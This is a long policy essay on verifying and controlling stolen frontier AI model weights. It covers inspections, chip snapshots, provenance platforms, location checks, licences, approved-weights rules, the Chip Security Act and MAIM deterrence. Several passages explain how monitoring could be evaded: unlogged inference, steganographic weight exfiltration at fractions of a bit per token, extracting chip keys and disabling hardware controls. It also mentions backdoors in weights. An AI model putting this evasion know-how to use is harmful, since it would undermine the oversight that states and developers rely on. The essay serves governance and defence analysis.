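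The thief might instead declare a permitted model, such as an open one, and run the stolen model on some of the same chips. If the log attributes the stolen model's answers to the permitted model, re-running a sample should expose the mismatch. If the log omits them, inspectors have to notice the unlogged work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the fleet of 2,000 would use 2% of the capacity. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so a power meter might not reveal a gap of that size.

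Chip snapshots could reveal a much smaller discrepancy. Shavit suggests that chips could also take snapshots during inference, and the operator would then have to show that each snapshot came from a registered model. By Shavit's sampling formula, inspecting about 120 of the 100,000 chips each month would give a 90% chance of finding the fleet. For the same chance of finding the cyber programme's 200 chips, inspectors would have to check about 1,200 chips a month, and for a team using 16 chips, about 15,000.

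The method could work even for the larger worldwide fleet. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips took snapshots, inspectors would need to check about 300,000 chips a year. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 300 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But most chips now in use were not built to take trustworthy snapshots, and without a provenance rule, inspectors would have no reason to flag a snapshot of stolen weights that had been registered.

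If the thief runs the model outside declared sites, inspectors have no logs to check or chips to sample, and must again search for a small covert fleet. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small deployments, because so few people need to know about them. They suggest that on-chip features or network taps might keep a frontier model contained, for example by encrypting its weights so that only monitored chips can use them. That could prevent a later theft, but would not affect a copy already stolen in usable form.

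### Prototypes since 2025

No country has built a system like this. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage one to three years. Both of the paper's main designs need a neutral data centre that each side can inspect and trust, and Harack and colleagues are not yet certain that anyone can build one.

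Researchers have made more progress on individual parts. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform for provenance records. An engineer submits a training job, and the platform produces a signed document containing hashes of the data and the resulting model. Anyone can check whether a model file matches the document. A treaty would need the platform to be outside the operator's control, since a government that controlled it could sign a false record for a stolen model.

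*Seal, Then Sample* addresses the re-running problem by having the operator commit to a record of the whole computation before an auditor randomly chooses parts of it for the operator to prove cryptographically. The tests range from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to a model with 70 billion parameters. An operator can still refuse to give a proof after seeing which parts were chosen, so a treaty would need to treat repeated refusals as a violation.

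False alarms are a serious problem for any system that checks millions of answers. A test that wrongly flagged one honest answer in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms in a day of a million checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that the verifier can update after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

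That test is meant to detect an intruder who smuggles weights out of a data centre by hiding them in a model's answers. In trials on four models, it quickly detected attackers who did not know the random seed. It missed some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, at least within the 250 answers tested.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an attacker who hid just 0.1 bits per token in the output of 200,000 chips could steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the attacker controls all the output. Still, re-running answers may be more useful for stopping a theft at the developer's data centre than for recognising the stolen model later in someone else's.

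### The price of checking everything

Operators would have to keep logs that might contain medical records, trade secrets or military plans. Some AI companies currently offer customers a service that stores none of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting logs after a few days, letting large customers store their own logs, and exempting small customers. Storage is cheap, adding about 0.01% to the cost of inference. The political problem is harder, because governments will not want to log their spies' questions, even in encrypted form. Exempting intelligence agencies would make the treaty easier to sign, but they are the most likely users of a stolen model.

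Every large site would need the equipment, or operators could move forbidden work to the sites without it. Precise measurement might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which means millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. *A system overview* aims to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%, using parts already on the market.

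Operators also keep changing registered models by fine-tuning them or storing them at lower precision, and each new version has a different hash. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for verifiable AI services, gives every version a new identifier. If each version needed a full review, operators would update their models less often or press for weaker reviews.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes rechecking only the parts of a model that changed and keeping a family tree of its versions. This would save a lot of work, but the tree still depends on the evidence for its first entry, because a thief could truthfully document every change made since the theft.

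## Controls built into AI chips

A register of models works only if operators log their jobs truthfully or inspectors catch those who don't. Chip makers could build some of the checks into the hardware, so that a chip reports its location or needs permission for certain kinds of work. Several of these controls restrict only training, so they would not hinder a state that runs a stolen model.

| Control | What it acts on | Effect on a stolen model | What it needs |
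|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Who has chips | None, if the chips are where they should be | A protected key in each chip |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Almost none for text | Modified servers and inspections |
| Separate training and inference modes | Training | None | New chips |
| Periodic licence | All use | Stops it if the issuer refuses to renew | New chips and a trusted issuer |
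| Meter | All use above a set amount | Slows heavy users only | A counter that owners cannot reset |
| Approved-weights rule | All use | Stops it unless the thief gets approval | A secure processor and a trusted approver |

### Checking where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a verifier's server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends it back. Light travels 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so:

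distance from the server ≤ 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer. Network delays make the result less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

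Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

Location checks could make it harder for a state under an export ban to collect smuggled chips, whether for training or for inference. They don't show what a chip is running, so a thief that bought its chips lawfully and keeps them where it said it would would pass every check.

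### Slow links between groups of chips

Training produces far more traffic between chips than inference does, and Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. In their example, inspectors allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow link from the group to anything else.

The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose a developer spreads that training run over 156 groups, or about 20,000 H100s, each group holding a full copy of the model and processing its own share of each batch of text. The groups must then combine their corrections to the weights, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. With 200 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, each group sends 400 gigabytes per batch and receives as much. If a batch has 16 million tokens, the run has 1.25 million batches, one every 2.4 seconds. Each group's outside link would have to carry about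 1.3 terabits a second in each direction.

The same 128 chips running the finished model generate about 32,000 tokens a second, or one megabit a second of text. If they take in ten times as much text as they generate, they need about 11 megabits a second in total, less than a hundred-thousandth of what training needs.

A cap of 100 megabits a second would leave plenty of room for text, but one exchange of gradients would take almost nine hours and the whole training run about 1,270 years. A developer that used only a single group would need 15 years.

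Better training methods weaken this result. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that needs 500 times less communication than ordinary training. If it worked equally well across 156 groups, the exchanges would take only two and a half years. A cap of 20 megabits would raise that to almost 13 years and still leave room for text, but inspectors would have to keep revising the cap as methods improved.

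The limit would also do little to enforce a treaty with a very low training cap, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. At the worked example's training speed, a single group of 128 H100s could reach that cap in about seven and a half months.

The United States has tried a much looser limit on link speed. Its October 2022 export rules covered only chips with very fast links, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 whose links carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The government dropped the link-speed test a year later, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Scher and Thiergart's 20-megabit cap would let 128 chips together send only 2.5 megabytes a second.

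The slow link would barely hinder a thief. The fleet of 10,000 copies fits into 16 groups that don't need to exchange data with each other. Each group has 10,240 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with two trillion parameters at one byte each. Loading the example model through the slow link would take 22 hours, and fine-tuning it on a billion tokens within one group would take less than seven hours.

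The limit allows chips to run models by design, because honest companies need to do that and Scher and Thiergart want a limit those companies can accept. It would still stop a thief from using the same chips to train a much larger successor, which matters if the stolen model is helping with AI research. It is also one of the easier controls to introduce. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

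### Chips that only run models

A chip maker could instead sell chips with a locked training mode, or chips designed only for inference. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the tools governments should start developing early.

Training a model and running one are hard to tell apart inside a chip, because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, since the model generates a lot of text while it is being trained. Nvidia tried to limit one kind of work on a chip in 2021, when it roughly halved the speed at which one of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ether. Within weeks, the company released a test version of its software that largely removed the limit.

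Even a perfect lock would leave a stolen model running normally, because inference is what these chips are for.

### Licences and meters

A periodic licence is a signed message that lets a chip work for a set time. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. Licences cover every kind of work, so an issuer could shut down a stolen model by declining to renew the licences of the chips running it.

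The issuer would need a reason to refuse to renew a licence. If the theft were detected, an intelligence service could tell the issuer privately, and the issuer could let the thief's licences lapse without publishing any evidence. If licences lasted 90 days, the thief's chips would all stop working within 90 days. The issuer would keep renewing the licences if nobody had noticed the theft.

A meter limits how much work a chip does. A meter that counts operations slows training before it slows text generation. In the worked example, chips run at 40% of their maximum speed in training but at 10% when they generate text. An allowance of 10% of the maximum would cut training to a quarter of its speed but would not slow the thief's fleet, which generates text. A meter that counts hours of use would limit both equally, but an allowance small enough to restrict the fleet would also restrict any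 honest company with as many chips.

### Letting chips load only approved weights

Petrie and colleagues proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, in 2024. In Scher and Thiergart's description, a secure processor beside each AI chip enforces agreed rules. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

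Such a processor could also enforce a rule about weights:

1. An approver signs a list of model hashes and names the operators who may run each model.
2. When an operator loads a model, the processor computes its hash.
3. The processor lets the chip run the model only if the list pairs that hash with that operator.

The list needs to name approved operators as well as hashes. If it listed only hashes, a thief could run an exact copy, because the developer would already have had that file approved. With operators on the list, an exact copy would not run because the thief is not an approved operator, and a fine-tuned copy would not run because its hash is new. The rule would work even if nobody noticed the theft, which makes it the most useful of these controls against stolen weights.

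The thief's remaining option on these chips would be to alter the weights slightly and apply for approval as their developer. The approver would then need evidence of who trained the model, as with a model register.

The rule would heavily burden everyone else. A processor cannot distinguish weights from other numbers by their values alone, so the approver would also have to restrict what software the chips run. Weights change every few seconds during training, so training would need separate permission. Universities and small companies would want exemptions for small models, and the approver would have to set the size limit.

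### Keeping owners out of their own chips

All these controls have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, here a state with good laboratories and years of physical access. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for this. Nvidia already sells chips with protected areas that can keep code and data secret even from the operator, but a well-resourced state might be able to break into them.

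Stolen weights make it easier for a chip owner to get around the controls, because running a model takes fewer chips than training one. Suppose a laboratory could disable the controls on ten chips a day. It would need five and a half years to prepare the 20,000 chips for the training run, but only 200 days for the fleet of 2,000 and two days for the specialist team's 16. Tamper resistance strong enough to enforce a cap on training may therefore be too weak to stop someone from running a stolen model.

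If the laboratory found a flaw in the chip's design, it might be able to unlock every chip at once. The issuer's signing key would be even more valuable to a thief, since anyone with a copy could approve any licence. Several parties could each hold part of the key, so that stealing one part would not be enough to approve a licence and no government could approve one alone. But if the United States and China both had to sign, either could block the other's licences. If only one signature were needed, each country could approve its own violations.

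In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. No company appears to sell a FlexHEG processor for AI chips yet. Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of further research, but they noted that inspectors with physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

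### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Governments and companies have made the most progress on location verification. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exported AI chips to support it within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

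Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes and criticises the committee's version. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some mechanism for detecting whether chips had been diverted to "destinations of concern". It could choose signal-delay checks, but periodic audits at the customer's site would also qualify. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it wished. Companies would have to report chips they could not account for and any signs of tampering.

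Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a customer might have time to prepare for an audit. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly tried to fool inspectors by setting up dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the law would cost the government only about $12 million to run through 2031.

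Congress is close to passing some version of the Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Of the other two export bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

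Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, although the law does not yet require this. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to Commerce Department auditors. It uses server readings and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date.

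Neither the Act nor Nvidia's tool would check which model a chip is running. Rehman points to an optional provision that could help later, under which Commerce may keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Treaty inspectors could start their own count from that record.

### Chips outside the controls

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Engineers could add some controls to the rest, but only if the owners cooperated.

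Older chips without the control become less of a problem for a limit on training over time. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the control, older chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. A state could struggle to assemble enough of them for a frontier training run. But a thief who only wants to run a model needs 2,000 older chips, or one in 10,000 of those that exist now, and would have little trouble finding them while they still work.

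Smuggling adds to the supply. In March, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be more than 60,000 chips, or thirty fleets. The Act might reduce future smuggling, but a mechanism it introduces in late 2027 will not be in chips smuggled earlier.

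Chinese companies also make AI chips, and the United States cannot legally require controls in them. Huawei produces hundreds of thousands of its Ascend chips. They are slower than Nvidia's best, and engineers would have to adapt the software that runs the stolen model, but the weights can run on chips other than those used to train them. The MATCH Act might limit how many chips China can make, which would matter for a public service or a new training run but hardly for a fleet of 2,000. For controls to cover Chinese chips, China would have to agree to build in equivalent ones, presumably under a treaty that gave it a share in issuing approvals.

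### Surveillance, sabotage and lost sales

Buyers may not want a foreign company or government to monitor their data centres. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none. This worry is easy to answer for location checks because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, they may reveal only a chip's general location and they spare the owner a visit from inspectors. An approved-weights rule is more intrusive, because the processor has access to the models themselves. Its designers could make the processor report only a yes or no, but buyers would have to trust that it sent nothing else.

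If a chip needs permission to work, whoever issues that permission can withhold it. A government could use this power in a trade dispute, and a hacker who got into the issuer's systems could interrupt hospitals and banks along with the intended target. Expiring licences are safer than a remote off switch because the chip does not need to accept outside commands and its owner knows when the licence will run out. Longer licences would give honest owners more time to resolve a dispute, but they would give a thief the same extra time. Location checks avoid the problem because they do not need to disable anything.

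Chip makers worry most about sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and its rivals, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Sputnik reports that three companies that make tracking technology argue that reliable checks would increase exports by speeding up approvals, though they have an interest in saying so.

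The Chinese embassy's spokesman has warned that the three bills would damage global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tracking is unlikely to cost Nvidia much in China, where export limits have already cut its business. Faisal notes that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

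The industry's objection to location checks looks weak now that its largest member is making them compulsory for some customers. The objection is much stronger against licences and approved-weights rules, because a government that could buy Huawei chips without such controls would have a good reason to do so, even if those chips were slower. Each purchase would add to the supply of chips that can run any model their owner has.

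## Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Unlike the schemes discussed so far, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not need cooperation from a company, a government or a chip maker. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to it. Because MAIM does not require an agreement, a state that steals a model may not be breaking one. Theft matters here because it can make a state stronger without its rivals knowing, and because copied weights are hard to sabotage.

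### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear deterrents. Rivals' survival would also be at risk if that state lost control of its AI, so they have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

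They would follow an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe. It starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and moves up to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that such a ladder gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker try a covert method, even if unsure it will work, before using a violent one.

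The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, though MAIM relies on acting first instead of retaliating. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default, meaning that states are already in this position whether or not they have a policy on it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This account fairly describes what states could do, but it is less clear that it describes what they are doing. In April 2025, Abecassis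 asked why, apart from export controls, nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states must work to keep MAIM stable, even if it is the default. It recommends that rivals discuss which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, develop better means of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians. It also recommends inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

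### What rivals would have to see

A state that wants to deter its rivals needs some idea of how far ahead they are. It can estimate this from published models, test results and espionage. A secret theft of model weights narrows the gap without changing most of this evidence.

It also has to find large AI projects, and a thief can skip the training run, which is the easiest part to see.

Hendrycks proposes drawing MAIM's example red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research on building better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of one AI researcher. This would largely involve running models, so a thief could approach the red line without a frontier training run. In the worked example, 10,000 copies ran on 2,000 H100s, with perhaps another 8,000 H100s for experiments.

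This red line suits theft better than a training-compute threshold does, because it applies to anyone who runs such a fleet, whoever trained the model. It is still hard to notice when someone has crossed it. A satellite might find the site, but a photograph does not show whether the AIs inside are designing their successors or writing business software. Analysts are also likely to concentrate on countries known to have frontier models, so they could miss a country that had secretly stolen a model and had none of its own.

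Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish recursion from AI-assisted research, which companies already do. The boundary between them is gradual. Abecassis calls this a "salami slicing" problem, because a state can move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this shift may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

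A thief with few chips would probably make slow progress. Ten thousand H100s are about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for the Omaha site alone, and training better successors would eventually take many more. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. A state that already has many large data centres is a more serious concern. It could run a stolen model on a small share of its known chips, then assign the rest to it once the research was going well.

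### How MAIM's authors treat theft

Hendrycks and colleagues call "superpower-proof" information security implausible and aim their security advice at rogue actors, such as terrorists. They list theft of model weights and sabotage among the covert acts on the escalation ladder. They also raise the idea of declared backdoors in weights, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. A thief who knew a model might contain one would have reason not to trust it with important work.

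They therefore seem to assume that deterrence has to work even if a major power steals models. Hendrycks and Khoja even suggest that such theft might reduce some of the pressure for war. They write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or "stealing their best models".

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, is one of the main critiques of MAIM. A commenter on it defends the MAIM paper and calls stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", maiming being the paper's term for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The commenter argues that rivals fear the gap between states more than the absolute level of anyone's AI, and that theft reduces the gap. The commenter also wants states to remain vulnerable to one another, and says that making projects harder to steal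 from is one of the changes that could undermine this.

If that is right, a developer that secures its weights perfectly could make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja take a milder position and warn only against protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Ordinary security against criminals would hardly qualify, although it would also make spying somewhat harder.

Stealing model weights is an odd kind of sabotage because it speeds up the thief and leaves the leader's project running, whereas disabling a training run slows the leader. If the danger is that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, two projects pose that danger after the theft instead of one.

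A secret theft is also a poor step on an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival can learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line, but it can't learn this from a theft it never notices.

### The case that theft keeps the balance

MAIM assumes that one state might pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, partly because superintelligence could be stolen. They thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

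Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state with level-30 AI might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, a rival could avoid domination by stealing model weights often enough not to fall too far behind, provided it also has the skill to use and improve the weights it steals.

A comparison with nuclear deterrence shows why this could matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worth attempting:

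V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from nuclear war if it does not, and I is the loss from making the attempt. If π is 10% and I is negligible, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate, which makes waiting dangerous.

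A rival with a stolen copy of the leader's model might be less weak, and so have less reason to strike first for fear of being left defenceless. But retaliation deters only if the other side expects it, so a secret copy won't deter a leader that believes it has the only one.

So theft can restrain a leader that knows about it or considers it likely. If the leader doesn't suspect a theft, only the thief is restrained, because it knows the gap is smaller than it looks and has less reason to attack. Even this restraint may not last. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay notes that during a recursion, a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability. If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a copy stolen three months ago would be as outdated as one stolen two and a half years ago is today.

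### The case that hidden theft upsets it

Suppose the United States believes it is a year ahead of China, but China secretly copied the best American model last month. American leaders might take a harder line in a dispute over Taiwan because they expect to win any confrontation. China's leaders might refuse to back down because they know China is closer than it appears. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised it. Two sides could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. They add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting".

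Fear of theft could also cause false alarms. Once governments accept that a rival might have stolen a frontier model, they can no longer be reassured by the absence of a training run. An ordinary data centre might be running automated researchers on stolen weights, and the country that owns it would struggle to prove otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced AI there. A state that feared theft could make a similar mistake about many more data centres.

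A third country's sabotage can accidentally put the thief in the lead. This would happen if Russia sabotaged the leading American project without knowing that China had copied the model.

These risks are greatest when only the thief knows about the theft. If an intelligence service has witnessed it, that service's government can correct its estimate of the gap and privately warn the thief against automated research without first convincing an inspectorate.

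The argument that theft is destabilising seems stronger when the theft goes undetected. The argument that theft is stabilising depends on the leader believing that its lead is insecure, and a general suspicion of theft can produce that belief even if no theft has occurred. An undetected theft mainly causes the leader to miscalculate.

### Sabotage against copied weights

Attacks on AI projects work best while a model is still in training. Even then, Abecassis expects them to cause delay more than failure, because developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a version they saved before the damage. But a thief already has the finished weights. In the worked example, they take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. No cyberattack can reach a copy kept offline.

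Attackers would therefore have to target the thief's chips. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips in the worked example, 8,900 copies would keep running. A training run is more fragile because a single failure can interrupt it.

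Missiles could destroy the whole site. Replacing 10,000 H100s would cost about $400 million, at $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, and a state with other data centres could restart the model in those without waiting for replacements. A fleet of 2,000 chips needs only about three megawatts, so it could also be housed in the middle of a city. The advice to build remote data centres was meant for much larger projects.

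Sabotage would do more to slow a thief's efforts to improve on the stolen model, because a much better successor would probably need a large training run, which would be as vulnerable as any other. Rivals who found that run could delay it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players acting as the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

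The most severe threats on the escalation ladder do not require finding the weights. A state could threaten the thief's economy or armed forces, and backup copies of the weights would not weaken that threat. Abecassis calls this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which works by making the project fail. Punishment is generally less stable than denial and more likely to escalate, and a government would need to be very sure of the theft before risking a war over it.

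### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis draws on established deterrence theory to list seven conditions a threat must meet, and finds that MAIM falls short on several. The table's middle column summarises his assessment, and the last column applies the same conditions to a theft that only the thief knows about.

| Condition | Abecassis on MAIM | With a hidden theft |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act requires crossing the red line | The example line comes dangerously late | Still true of automated research, but no longer of a line drawn at frontier training |
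| Rivals can monitor the line | Very hard from abroad | Harder, because they may be watching the wrong country |
| Rivals can state the line clearly | Hard, because progress is gradual | No real change |
| The threatened attack would work | It would probably only cause delay | Less likely, because the thief has spare copies |
| Rivals are willing to attack | Doubtful for open attacks | Less likely, because the evidence is weak |
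| The cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the prize is world dominance | Less likely, because the thief has less to lose |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain | Weaker, if the thief expects to stay hidden |

Several of these conditions combine in a simple calculation. Suppose a state would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if rivals wrecked it. Let p be the chance that rivals discover the project in time and s the chance that their sabotage then works. On average, the project is a bad bet only if:

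p × s > G / (G + L)

To deter a project whose gain from success is ten times its loss from being stopped, rivals must have a 91% chance of both finding and stopping it. If their sabotage works only 80% of the time, they cannot reach that figure even if they detect every project. Hidden theft lowers both the chance of detection and the chance that sabotage works. It also reduces the loss, because the thief never paid for the training run. Halving the loss would raise the required chance to 95%.

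Real leaders may be more cautious than this calculation assumes. Abecassis notes that governments are often risk-averse, and a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war might deter them even when the average outcome looks good. The threat of broader punishment also raises L. Still, the calculation shows why a modest loss of visibility can matter when the prize is very large.

Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, drawn at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These would be easier to monitor but would do less about models that already exist. A chip limit loose enough for ordinary business would also allow a fleet of 2,000 chips.

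### Spying that doubles as stealing

Inspections could make up for some of this lost visibility, but a state first has to persuade its rivals to accept them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to provide the leverage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect. Until inspections begin, states have to rely on spying.

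Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to doubt that they could see enough.

One problem is that states may monitor the wrong things. MAIM emphasises compute, chips and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms, model designs or use of data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Stealing weights is another way to gain capability, and theft could be harder to anticipate because the thief may not have made any technical progress of its own.

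If AI can improve suddenly, rivals also may not detect a breakthrough in time to act on it. Theft shortens the warning time further, since a state can gain a frontier model in the time it takes to copy its weights.

Arnold also expects development to be spread across many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models. This gives foreign intelligence services more to monitor and thieves more targets.

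Arnold's remaining objection is the most relevant to theft. MAIM needs espionage, but a company that discovers an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is there to measure its progress or to steal its secrets. Arnold points out that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying for the sake of stability. An AI power that did the same would leave a rival's spies close to its weights. If it expelled every spy instead, rivals would find it harder to observe and so, under MAIM, more alarming.

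Inspections would partly solve this, because inspectors can confirm what a data centre is doing without unrestricted access to its network. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections. As with a treaty, inspectors would also have to check which weights the chips were running.

### RAND's critique and the reply

Within weeks of the paper's publication, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND published a commentary on it (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Michael Mazarr has since restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war,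 and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a believable threat might fail. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage doesn't happen. Theft strengthens this objection, because a thief that continues risks losing chips and facing diplomatic trouble, but doesn't risk losing the model itself.

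Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is largely right about hidden theft, since even without MAIM a government could misjudge a rival that has stolen weights and might attack it in a panic. Clear warnings and a gradual escalation ladder would at least give both sides time to think.

They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that warning. But everyone would see the effects of such an attack. A vague threat is less of a problem than a government not knowing that a rival has done something it wants to deter, and further talks between governments would not help much if one of them was hiding a stolen model from the other.

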